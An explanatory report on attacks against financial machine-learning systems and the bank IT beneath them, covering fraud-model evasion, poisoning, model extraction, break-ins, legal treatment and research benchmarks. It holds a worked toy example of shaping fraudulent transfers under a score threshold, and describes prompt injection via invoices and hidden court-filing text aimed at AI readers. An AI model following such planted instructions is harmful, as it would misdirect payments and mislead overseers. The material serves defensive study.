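# Attacks on AI Systems in Finance and on the IT Infrastructure Beneath Them

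## Which financial decisions do machines make, and what can be attacked?

Attacks on AI systems in finance are attempts to change, copy or stop the automated decisions of banks, lenders, payment firms and traders. Most of these decisions come from machine-learning models, programs that derive their rules from past examples. Such a model may approve or decline a card payment in a fraction of a second, or estimate the chance that a borrower will default. An attacker can feed the model inputs that lead to the wrong answer, often with only the access any customer has, or can break into the computers, networks and suppliers that run it.

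### A card payment

When a customer taps a card in a shop or enters its number online, the merchant's payment firm sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank has a second or two to answer. The request is a short record of named fields: card number, amount, merchant, country, time, and whether the customer entered a PIN. Data in this form is called *tabular data*.

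The bank can learn little from the request alone, since €400 at an electronics shop is ordinary for one cardholder and very unusual for another. Its software therefore also uses other data, such as the account's history and past reports about the merchant, to compute *features* for the model. These might include the number of payments in the last hour or the gap between this amount and the customer's usual spending. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount, merchant and time of a payment, but can shift the customer's average spending only slowly and can't change the account's age.

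Most fraud models are conventional. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, questioned 13 of them in mid-2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), they fought fraud with established techniques such as gradient boosting, and none used generative AI for this. Gradient boosting builds a long series of small decision trees, each a few yes-or-no questions about the features, and fits every new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. The trees' outputs add up to a number *F*, which the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*F*)) turns into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of fraud. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same workshops that some banks also use neural networks, mainly for fraud.

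The bank also sets a *decision threshold*, the score above which its system blocks, refuses or refers a case. In the simplest case, the threshold depends on two costs, the loss *L* when a fraud goes through and the cost *C* of blocking an honest payment, in lost fees and annoyed customers. If *p* is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, blocking it has the lower expected cost when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). With invented figures of €400 for *L* and €20 for *C*, the threshold is about 0.048, so the bank should block even a payment that is 95% likely to be honest. Real systems usually have several thresholds. A low score lets the payment through, a middle one makes the customer confirm it in an app, and a high one blocks it.

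An honest payment that the system blocks is a *false positive*. Because of false positives, a bank cannot simply lower the threshold when fraudsters improve. Suppose that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and that the model catches 80% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest payments. Out of a million payments, it flags 800 fraudulent ones and 4,995 honest ones, so only about one flagged payment in seven is fraudulent.

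Fraud investigators follow up the alerts. Their verdicts, and the payments that customers later dispute, become labelled examples for the next round of training. All the banks in the ECB's workshops kept people involved at some stage, though some involved them only after the decision, for example when a client complained.

How often a model is retrained matters to anyone who wants to corrupt the retraining. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of research on attacks against financial AI, describes pipelines that retrain continuously with little human intervention. None of the ECB's 13 banks let a model keep learning by itself after deployment. The sample is small, the banks were describing their own practice, and the supervisors warned against generalising from it, but for large European banks it is better evidence than a review of academic papers. Trading firms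 and young payment companies may well retrain more often.

### A loan application

A loan application passes through the same parts more slowly, and the customer supplies far more of the data. The applicant states an income, an employer, a rent and a purpose. The lender adds a file from a credit bureau, which collects records of people's debts and repayments. Sometimes, with the applicant's consent, the lender also adds recent bank transactions. The software uses this data to compute features such as the share of income that already goes on debt. The model estimates the probability of default, and the lender compares the estimate with its thresholds to decide whether to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to a loan officer.

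At the workshop banks, staff mostly made credit decisions with advice from models, though some banks approved small retail loans automatically. Larger loans and more complex products got more oversight. "Human in the loop" meant different things at different banks, and at some it meant only that an employee would explain the decision to a customer who asked. None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring, citing cost, development time and doubts about trustworthiness. Many ran their newer models alongside older scoring tools.

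Lending models are harder to retrain than models that screen card payments. A cardholder disputes a strange charge within weeks, but a lender may not find out that a loan is bad for a year or more, and it never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid. An application with an invented income can therefore stay in the training data for a long time as an ordinary approved loan.

### Other automated decisions

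Banks must also watch for money laundering. Models score customers and patterns of transfers, and compliance staff decide which of the resulting alerts to report to the authorities. When someone opens an account remotely, other software checks the identity document and compares its photograph with a selfie or live video. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, groups both tasks with fraud detection and describes AI that verifies users, assesses their risk and monitors their transactions in real time (EBA, 2025).

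Trading models forecast prices and choose or time orders, often too fast for a person to check each order. Some of their inputs are public (prices, other traders' orders, news), so anyone who can trade or publish can influence those inputs.

An *AI agent* is a language model that can use tools and take actions, such as placing an order or making a payment. Both financial firms and their customers may end up using agents. *The Mills Review*, written for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, predicts that retail finance will move from occasional decisions by people towards continuous services that customers delegate to AI.

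### How widely firms use them

More than 90% of the banks under ECB supervision use AI and 85% use generative AI, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a briefing for euro-area finance ministers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that answered *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, used AI. The Bank of England's earlier survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put the share at 75%, and at 58% in 2022, though the mix of respondents has changed.

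A bank counts as using AI even if its only AI tool writes up meetings. In the British survey, the largest group of AI systems, about 31%, served operations and IT. Adoption figures for particular decisions are lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 58% of industry respondents were using or piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling.

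The gap between deploying AI and trusting it is wider still for agents. Of the 105 British firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain steps, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times story that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). For now, an attacker looking for an automatic decision to target will therefore more often find a fraud or credit model than an agent with broad autonomy.

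### The IT underneath

A model's answer takes effect only through older systems. The *core banking system* keeps the ledger of accounts, balances and interest. In the *Risk Assessment Report of the European Banking Authority* (2026), 72% of banks named core banking and payment systems as a major source of IT spending. *Payment messaging* is the set of networks and formats through which banks instruct one another; Swift is the best known for cross-border payments. A message instructs another institution to change its ledger but carries no money itself, so a forged instruction can yield as much money as a robbery if the receiver accepts it.

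Banks rely on *financial market infrastructure*, the shared systems that carry out payments, clearing and settlement. Clearing determines who owes what to whom, and settlement is the final transfer.

Much of this runs on other companies' products. The workshop banks mostly built their own fraud and credit models but often ran them on rented cloud computers. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, the latter up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood the third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网). The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, warned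 that an incident at one widely used AI provider could affect many institutions at once.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in an IT system, an *exploit* is a working method of using it, and a *patch* is a change that removes the flaw. The ECB told the ministers that *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made it quicker and cheaper to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The ECB's latest annual review also found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, as Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The 92% figure does not measure how many banks an intruder could enter, because a deficiency found in a supervisor's review is not necessarily an exploitable vulnerability.

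Security specialists classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three aims that define cybersecurity in the glossary of the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026). Someone who copies the card records or the fraud model breaches *confidentiality*. An intruder who raises the model's decision threshold or edits a balance in the ledger breaches *integrity*. *Availability* fails when, for instance, attackers flood the scoring service with traffic until it stops responding (a denial-of-service attack). The bank must then approve payments without scoring them, decline them all, or fall back on a simpler method. Few of the banks in the ECB's workshops had explicit fallback procedures for a failure of their AI.

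### Attacks on the model itself

An *evasion attack* changes the input to a trained model to change its decision. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. It could be a payment whose amount and timing a thief has chosen so that it scores just under the threshold, or a photograph with small changes that mislead a face-matching program.

A *poisoning attack* happens earlier and corrupts the data or updates a model learns from. If criminals get enough fraudulent payments recorded as honest, the next version of the model may learn to approve them. *Model extraction* means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. The copy has commercial value and can also serve as a *surrogate model*, which the attacker uses to prepare attacks that may also work on the target.

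An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which change to the input moves the score most. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. A thief testing stolen cards has close to the least information an attacker can have, because the shop's terminal shows only "approved" or "declined" and not the score.

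Researchers report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that change the decision, by the study's own definition of success. That definition is worth checking in each study because the same results can produce different rates. Suppose a model catches 800 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, and an attack gets 200 of those 800 past it. One study could report 25%, counting only the frauds that the model used to catch, while another could report 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 now get through.

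Language models make two further attacks possible. In *prompt injection*, an attacker with no authority to instruct the model writes text that it takes as an instruction, such as a line in a supplier's invoice that directs a payment agent to a different account. In *information injection*, the attacker places false information, such as an invented press release, where an agent will take it as evidence rather than as an instruction.

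Zeng and colleagues sort these attacks into seventeen types, arranged by stage in a financial model's life. Poisoning belongs to training and updating, evasion to deployment, and prompt injection and deepfakes (synthetic faces or voices) to daily operation. They note that attackers in finance often use legitimate channels, paying, applying or trading like anyone else. They also conclude that the threats are "fundamentally algorithmic and system-level" and do not depend on software bugs. That conclusion follows partly from their selection of papers, which excluded studies of conventional cybersecurity with no machine-learning component. The G7 Cyber Expert Group considered a wider range of threats, including data leaks and compromised suppliers as well as poisoning and prompt injection.

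### Who attacks, and why

Payment fraudsters want money quickly. They hold stolen card details or a hijacked account, can try repeatedly at low cost, and learn from every refusal. Dishonest customers include applicants who inflate their income to get a loan and companies that embellish their accounts to look creditworthy. They act under their own names, perhaps only once, and many would not think of themselves as attackers. Market manipulators profit when other traders' programs react to orders or news they have planted, which requires neither a stolen identity nor a false application.

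Organised criminal groups also attack the IT infrastructure. They steal data to sell, lock systems for ransom or send fraudulent transfers, often after tricking an employee or customer into revealing a password. States and groups aligned with them may want intelligence, disruption or, in some cases, money. Politically motivated hacktivists mostly want to cause a visible outage.

According to the EBA, the IT incidents that EU banks reported most often were denial-of-service attacks, identity theft, and the theft or manipulation of data. The EBA linked many of the denial-of-service attacks to geopolitical actors. These reports give a rough idea of the mix of attacks, but they count incidents, not losses, and a website outage is much easier to notice than a fraud model that someone has learned to evade.

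## How does an attack on a model differ from a break-in to the system that runs it?

A bank can lose the same money to an attack on its model or to a break-in. An attack on the model makes it give a wrong answer while the computers run as their owners intended. In a break-in, the model may well give the right answer, but an intruder overrides the model, alters it or switches it off. The table compares the two. The *decision boundary* in its first row separates the inputs a model passes from those it stops.

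| | Attack on the model | Break-in to the system |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The decision boundary that the model learned | Faulty code, bad configuration or stolen credentials |
| Access needed | The ordinary customer channel, or a public one | Access the attacker should not have |
| Traces | Valid-looking business records, suspicious only in bulk | Logins, commands, changed files, unusual network traffic |
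| How the victim notices | Losses and complaints, often weeks later | Security alerts, unexplained changes, accounts that do not add up |
| Repair | Retraining, new features, new thresholds | A patch, corrected settings, new credentials |
| Is the repair complete? | No. It lowers the attack success rate, often at the cost of more false positives | Yes for that one flaw, if the bank fixes it everywhere and removes what the intruder left behind |

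### €50,000 by two routes

Suppose a criminal wants €50,000 out of a bank. He buys the details of a few hundred cards that the bank has issued and plans purchases of about €400 each, so 125 of them must succeed. If the fraud model catches 80% of ordinary card fraud, he needs about 625 attempts. He therefore shapes the payments. He picks shops, amounts and hours that suit the cardholders, watches which purchases go through, and adjusts the next ones to keep their scores under the threshold. If shaping raises the share that passes from 20% to 50%, 250 attempts are enough. (All these figures are invented.)

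Alternatively, the criminal sends the bank a forged order for a single transfer of €50,000. The fraud model correctly gives it a high score, and the bank's software holds it for review. But he has already tricked a payments employee into revealing her password, so he logs in as her, marks the transfer as checked and releases it. If the bank requires two people to release large sums, he needs two stolen logins.

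The shaped payments get through without any fault in the code. The model learned from past payments how to separate fraud from honest purchases, and it misclassifies some frauds because they resemble honest purchases in every field it uses. The stolen login works regardless of how the model classifies payments, because the bank mistakenly accepted a password as proof that the person typing it was the employee.

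The access they need differs just as much. The card fraudster sends requests through the same shops and networks as any customer, while the other criminal has to get into a staff system that no customer should reach. If the card fraudster had logged in to customers' online accounts instead of using their card numbers, he too would have begun with a break-in, but to those accounts rather than to the software that scores them.

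Afterwards, the bank's records of the shaped payments contain 250 correctly formed requests, each with a score and a result, and nothing in any single record marks it as an attack. Zeng and colleagues note that manipulation of financial models can succeed without causing immediate anomalies. An analyst might still notice that several dozen cards were used at the same few shops in one week, with more refusals than usual. The stolen login leaves more evidence, including a session from an unfamiliar device, a payment released at an odd hour, and the deceptive email in the employee's inbox. But an intruder with real credentials is much harder to notice than one who installs malicious software, because the log shows an employee releasing a payment, which she may do forty times a day.

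The bank learns of the shaped payments when cardholders read their statements and dispute the €400 charges, though some never look. After the break-in, the company missing €50,000 will probably call within a day or two, or the employee will notice a payment release she did not make. Early discovery helps less with the break-in because the whole sum left at once. The shaped payments take weeks, so a bank that recognises the pattern after the fortieth can still save most of the money.

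To repair the model, analysts label the disputed payments as fraud, retrain it, and perhaps add a feature that counts how many of the bank's cards were recently used at a shop for the first time. Until the new model is ready, they can lower the threshold for refusing payments at the shops in question, but this will also block more honest customers. To secure the login, the bank disables it, ends open sessions, issues new credentials, and checks what else the intruder accessed.

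A repair to an IT system fixes a particular flaw completely, whereas a repair to a model is usually partial even for the flaw that prompted it. Changing a stolen password shuts out everyone who holds the old one. Retraining a fraud model stops more payments of the kind it missed, and the criminal moves to other shops. Retraining cannot eliminate these errors while the bank still approves payments, because a thief who buys what the cardholder would have bought produces much the same record. IT repairs still leave other weaknesses in place. A new password does not prevent the criminal from deceiving another employee next month, and a patch for one vulnerability does not remove the undiscovered ones.

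### Attacks that combine the two

Suppose an intruder breaks into the database where a bank keeps its labelled payments and changes several thousand labels from "fraud" to "honest". The bank loses money months later, through ordinary payments that the retrained model approves. The security team can close the entry point in a day, but the bank remains exposed because any model trained on the altered records keeps what it learned from them. The bank also has to find and restore those records, then retrain every model built since the intrusion.

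An attacker can do the same damage without a break-in. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) imagines a lending start-up that invites internet users to rate examples of behaviour from risky to risk-averse and trains its credit model on the ratings. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated risk-averse. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. If the teenagers had bypassed a security control and changed the ratings by hand, few people would hesitate to call it hacking, but the corrupted model could be identical in both cases. The two kinds of attack therefore differ in the attacker's route rather than in the damage, and an investigator who has only the model cannot tell which kind took place.

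When a model file is stolen, the break-in comes first and the evasion follows. Suppose an intruder copies a bank's fraud model, and the bank then closes the hole and records a loss of confidential data. The thief still has white-box knowledge of the model. He can run millions of invented payments through it on his own computer, where the bank logs nothing, and then send the few that it scores as least suspicious. Changing passwords doesn't prevent this, so the bank has to assume that criminals know the model, and it has to replace it. A replacement trained on the same data may share many of the old model's weak spots, because separately trained models often learn similar decision boundaries. Attacks that use surrogate models work for the same reason, and Zeng and colleagues list such attacks on fraud-detection systems and trading agents.

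An attacker does not always need to steal the model. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes how two security researchers built a copy of the model used by Proofpoint, a commercial email filter. They searched the copy offline for messages that would pass, then got such messages past the real filter. The weakness became the first exploited flaw in a machine-learning system to enter the public US National Vulnerability Database.

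### The Associated Press hijack

On 23 April 2013, a false post on the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. Within three minutes, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Fake News, Real Crashes*). Prices recovered moments later (The Washington Times, 2018).

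The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that targeted organisations it considered hostile to the Syrian government, had taken over the account. In *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, the US Department of Justice alleged that members usually sent employees deceptive emails to collect usernames and passwords, then used them to deface websites and hijack social media accounts.

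For AP this was a break-in, and new credentials ended it. Nobody had entered the trading firms' systems, so the firms had nothing to patch. They had received false evidence through a channel they had chosen to trust, and the people or programs that acted on it were doing what they were supposed to do. Selling by programs is hard to separate from selling by people in the price record, so the episode is weak evidence about models in particular, but it is good evidence that a break-in at one company can mislead decisions at hundreds of others that have done nothing wrong by the usual standards of IT security.

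A trading program that checked only where this news item came from would not have caught it, because it really did come from AP's account. Comparing it with other outlets' reports would have exposed it, but that takes time, and traders pay for news because they want to act before everyone else. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading systems and found none that both verified a story's origin and checked it against other outlets.

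The break-in gave the hijackers the use of AP's reputation. Attackers may not need that reputation to mislead today's trading agents. Wang and Saxena tested an attacker who could only post from a public account, and two invented reports of 30 words each changed their test agent's decision on all 15 stocks they tried.

### Is this just ordinary security work?

It can be argued that an attack on a model is a security problem like a break-in, because it compromises integrity. A bank needs its systems to produce correct decisions, and an attacker has made one of them produce a wrong one. Siva Kumar and colleagues define the study of attacks on machine learning by the three usual security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Banks already employ people who log events, restrict access, stage test attacks and respond to incidents. The Proofpoint flaw was given a catalogue number,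 as other security flaws are. Security teams have also long dealt with problems that no patch removes, such as spam, deceptive emails and floods of traffic.

The combined attacks strengthen this argument. If a security team handles intrusions and a separate data science team handles the model, the security team can fix the vulnerability in the training database while the data scientists keep retraining on the altered records because nobody told them. A stolen model file is easy to misjudge for the same reason. Someone who thinks only about confidential data will consider the incident over once the intruder has gone.

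Those who want attacks on models treated separately from break-ins argue that no patch for them exists, even in principle. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that CERT, a federally funded American centre that studies vulnerabilities, issued a notice about attacks on models. An ordinary notice lists a product, its affected versions and the update to install. This one covered every classifier trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction behind neural networks, because the weakness comes from how such models learn. The wording does not cover boosted trees, which many banks use against fraud, but they too learn a boundary between classes from limited examples.

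A second difference is that repairing a model can inconvenience honest customers. A patch to a login page barely affects them, but a stricter fraud model declines some of their payments, so the head of card payments has a stake in the decision and security staff cannot make it alone. Testing also differs. An engineer can check whether a server has the latest patch, but testing how well a model resists attack means attacking it repeatedly with new methods and measuring how often they succeed. *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests that classical systems get their resilience from layered defences and redundancy, while that of machine-learning systems "may be much more human". A complete fix is even less likely for language models. Khanna notes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that OpenAI itself has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

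The integrity argument is right that one team, or at least one incident process, has to see both halves of a combined attack. The argument for separate treatment is right that retraining a model does not finish the work, since it changes how often attacks succeed without closing a hole. But it wrongly assumes that IT fixes last, because people go on revealing passwords however many patches a bank installs. A bank can record a misled model in the same system as a break-in, as long as nobody closes the case merely because the data scientists have retrained the model.

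### Where criminal law draws the line

Computer-misuse laws mostly depend on whether access was authorised. Calo and colleagues point out that the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, defines illegal access as access to a computer system "without right". A customer who sends a misleading payment request appears to have the right to use the channel. Both ways of obtaining the €50,000 are still fraud, but using the stolen login is also a computer offence.

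Under Britain's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. Anyone who pays with a card that isn't theirs represents, by doing so, that they have authority to use it, and according to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* it does not matter whether the merchant believes them. The Act also covers a representation submitted to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no person receives it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had found it unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. The Act removes that doubt, so a court does not need to decide whether a fraud model can be deceived.

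Using the stolen login also falls under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 1 punishes knowingly unauthorised access with up to two years in prison, and section 2 raises the maximum to five if the intruder intends to commit a further serious offence such as fraud. Copying data counts as access, so section 1 also covers the thief who takes the model file. Section 3 sets a maximum of ten years for unauthorised acts that are meant to impair a program or the reliability of data, or that recklessly risk doing so. It applies to the intruder who relabels the training data.

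Section 3 may also reach someone who uses only a permitted channel. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded his former employer's servers with emails, most of them in the name of its human resources manager. His lawyer argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. Mr Justice Jack answered that a householder with a letter box does not consent to having it choked with rubbish, and suggested asking what the company would have said if Lennon had requested permission first. By that test, no bank would permit a payment with a stolen card, or a thousand invented applications meant to corrupt its credit model.

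That reasoning probably applies better to poisoning than to evasion. Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, distinguished messages that the recipient merely does not want from messages that overwhelm the server. A payment that evades a fraud model leaves the bank's software running as before, so it looks more like an unwanted email, while poisoning is an attempt to make the program work worse. The comparison is only suggestive, because the judges applied an earlier wording of section 3 and decided only that Lennon had a case to answer. Prosecutors who can easily charge fraud also have little reason to test the point.

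Legal scholars in the United States have debated this question for years, mostly in relation to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Calo and colleagues found that the law could be read either way. They cited *United States v. Kane*, about a man who discovered that pressing an electronic poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the CFAA because he had not bypassed any security measure. The skateboarders could similarly claim that they had followed the start-up's rules.

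Two years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues examined eight kinds of attack on machine learning and concluded that evasion was unlikely to violate the CFAA, because the attacker bypasses no technical barrier and does not impair the system or its data. (Security engineers who call evasion an integrity failure use "integrity" more broadly than the law does.) They found that poisoning probably counted as damage and that exploiting faulty software violated the law on every reading. Copying a model through queries risked violating the law only in parts of the country where courts treated a breach of a website's terms of service as hacking. Kendra Albert, one of the lawyers on the paper, told SC Media that attacking a model is more like playing Go Fish, a children's card game of questions and answers, than like hacking a computer.

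In 2021 the Supreme Court largely settled the regional dispute in *Van Buren v. United States*. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the Court's test is whether the gates to a computer, or to an area within it, are up or down for a particular user. Someone who may enter does not break the hacking law merely by entering for a forbidden purpose. Under this test, an employee who releases the €50,000 with her own login probably commits fraud but not unauthorised access, while an outsider who uses her password commits both.

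Language models have reopened the argument over what counts as unauthorised access, because their restrictions somewhat resemble access controls. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who gets around those restrictions with a crafted prompt has accessed the system without authorisation. He compares this to SQL injection, an established and illegal attack that manipulates a database into revealing or changing data. He concedes that a court might regard the restrictions as a speed bump rather than a real barrier. Khanna argues that hiding instructions in a web page or document is not unauthorised access, because the attacker only writes text in a place of their own and an agent with valid permission reads it. The two are partly discussing different attacks, since Kilovaty's attacker enters the prompt directly and Khanna's leaves it for an agent to find. Albert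 and colleagues considered both attacks and thought there was a reasonable case that each broke the law, though courts could read the law more narrowly.

A federal appeals court has since ruled on who "accesses" a site when an agent visits it. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). That ruling concerned agents that follow their users' wishes, so it does not settle whose access it is when a stranger's hidden text has taken over a bank customer's payment agent.

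Courts can also punish this kind of trick without calling it hacking. In the same month, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who hid white text in his court filings instructing any AI that read them to agree with him. Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that the judge relied on the rule that people must file documents in good faith.

The scope of hacking law also affects how well firms protect their models. Siva Kumar and colleagues welcomed a narrow reading of the law, since firms that cannot rely on their terms of service have to build technical defences, and researchers can test models with less fear of prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, acts against companies with poor security. Calo and colleagues worried that if the agency does not count tricking a model as a security failure, companies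 may have less reason to make their models robust. They proposed that it treat poor resistance to known attacks as a separate kind of unfair practice. A bank that refunds defrauded cardholders has its own reason to improve its model, but a firm whose model's mistakes harm other people may not.

American prosecutors pursued the break-in behind the false AP post. The Justice Department's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy* describes an 11-count indictment in 2018 for conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The Washington Times reported that both men were still at large at the time and that a third had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016. Someone who publishes the same lie from their own account doesn't steal a password or an identity. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already treat such false reports as market manipulation, whether people or programs do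 the trading.

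## How can a fraudulent payment be made to look legitimate to a fraud model?

A thief with a stolen card can shape a payment to evade the fraud model, but each departure from the payment he would have preferred makes it less useful to him. Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem. The thief looks for the change that lowers the score to the decision threshold with the least loss to him, while still getting what he wants from the payment.

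Let *x* be the payment he would make if there were no fraud model, *x′* the altered one, *s* the model's score and *τ* the threshold. He looks for the *x′* that minimises the cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), on these conditions:

- *s*(*x′*) ≤ *τ*, so that the bank lets the payment through
- *x′* is a possible payment, with a positive amount, an existing shop and so on
- *x′* differs from *x* only in fields that he controls
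- *x′* still brings him at least the sum *v*

Altering a payment to fool the model may bring the attacker a delay, a smaller haul, the price of another stolen card or a higher risk of arrest. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), a study of models that recognise fake websites, found that resistance to attack depended on the least burdensome permitted change still available to the attacker, regardless of model type or feature set. If the same holds for payments, a bank gains little by making nine kinds of change burdensome while a tenth stays easy.

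### A toy fraud score

Suppose a bank scores transfers with this invented formula and blocks any that score above 0:

log-odds of fraud = −4 + 0.8 × (amount ÷ usual amount) + 1.5 if the payee is new + 1.2 if it is night + 0.9 × (earlier payments that day)

The *F* in the earlier formula for the probability *p* is the *log-odds* of fraud. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of fraud, and each extra point multiplies the odds of fraud by about 2.7. The customer usually pays €100 at a time. A thief who has got into her online account wants to send €500 to his own account. A payee counts as new for the first week.

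| Payment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €500 at night to a new payee | 2.7 | Blocked |
| €500 by day to a new payee | 1.5 | Blocked |
| €310 by day to a new payee | −0.02 | Passes |
| A further €190 to the same payee that day | −0.08 | Passes |
| Five daytime payments of €100 to a known payee | −3.2, −2.3, −1.4, −0.5, 0.4 | Only the fifth is blocked |

Waiting until morning lowers the first transfer's fraud score by 1.2 points and delays the thief by a few hours. To get the same reduction by sending less, he would have to give up €150. The daytime transfer is still 1.5 points above the threshold, so he splits it in two, and the whole €500 gets through.

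The five small payments to a known payee score much lower, but a thief gains nothing by paying the customer's landlord. He needs a payee the customer already uses and he can profit from, such as a large online shop whose goods he can resell.

The last term of the formula is a simple example of a feature that aggregates past payments. It prevents the thief from repeating the €310 transfer until the account is empty. His second transfer to the new payee can be at most €200 and his third at most €87.50, and the bank blocks a fourth of any size. He can take no more than €600 a day, so stealing €2,000 takes him four days, during which the customer may check her balance and notice the theft.

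He also has to know her usual amount. If he assumes €100 and it is actually €60, his first transfer of €310 scores 1.6, and the bank blocks it and perhaps freezes the account. A thief logged in to the account can read the history, but one with only a card number has to guess.

The bank could lower its threshold instead. The 4.8% threshold from the earlier cost calculation is about −3 on this scale. At that level the bank would block every transfer to a new payee, however small, and the customer's own second €100 payment of the day.

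### Why a payment is harder to alter than a picture

Most methods for finding adversarial examples come from research on images. A program can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without a person noticing. It decides which way to change each pixel by calculating the *gradient*, a list of how fast the score rises or falls as each input increases. In the toy formula, the gradient's entry for the amount ratio is always 0.8. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the inputs change, so the program recalculates it after every small step.

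Gradient-based attacks work badly on payment records, partly because many fields have only a few possible values. Software often stores the card brand as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that brand, and a gradient step can turn this into a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard. Some fields also depend on others. A loan of €10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of €332, so if an attack lowers the amount without changing the instalment, a simple check would reject the record. The attacker also cannot change some fields, such as the age of the account.

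Boosted trees pose a further problem for the attacker because their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so he can't use it to work out how to change a payment. If a tree splits on whether the amount exceeds €200, going from €150 to €160 changes nothing, while going from €200 to €201 may change the score a lot. He has to try different values and watch the result, or develop the attack on another model.

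*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rules about valid records and controllable fields matter. The researchers trained a small neural network on each of four public datasets, attacked it using gradients, and counted the altered records that changed the model's decision and were valid. On a dataset of online card payments, an attack that could change anything ruined the model's ability to rank frauds above honest payments, but none of the successful records was valid. When the attack repaired each record after every step, so that each card had one brand again, the count rose to an average of 93.7. When the attack was also limited to fields that a fraudster controls, the count fell to 4.3, and the model ranked frauds almost as well as before the attack.

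Loan data gave the opposite result. Only 3.7 valid successes remained when the researchers filtered out invalid records after the attack, but 2,071 did when they kept the instalment consistent during the attack. Restricting that attack to fields a borrower controls raised the count to 2,832.3, because those records broke no other rules. According to *FraudBench*, the results differed because the loan model relied on fields borrowers can influence, while the payment model relied on fields fraudsters cannot reach. A bank can therefore get some idea of its exposure before an attack by checking how much of the score comes from fields the customer fills in.

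These counts include every changed decision, even an honest payment that the attack pushed over the threshold, so they are not counts of successful frauds. The figures for the attack with the rules built in cover only the neural network. For boosted trees, the researchers ran an attack that needs no gradients but ignores the rules, then removed the invalid records. On the online payment data, the neural network was the most robust of three model types before this filtering and the least robust after it. The researchers did not measure how well boosted trees withstand a fraudster who follows the rules from the start.

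An attack can fail because it uses the wrong decision threshold. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) tested three standard attacks from a public software library on a boosted-tree model that they had trained on part of a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications. The attacks, which needed no gradients from the model, tried to get 82 applications accepted that the model had correctly flagged as risky. Every attempt failed because the software stopped once the score fell below 0.5, while the model's threshold was 0.192. When the researchers gave the attacks the right threshold, all three succeeded every time.

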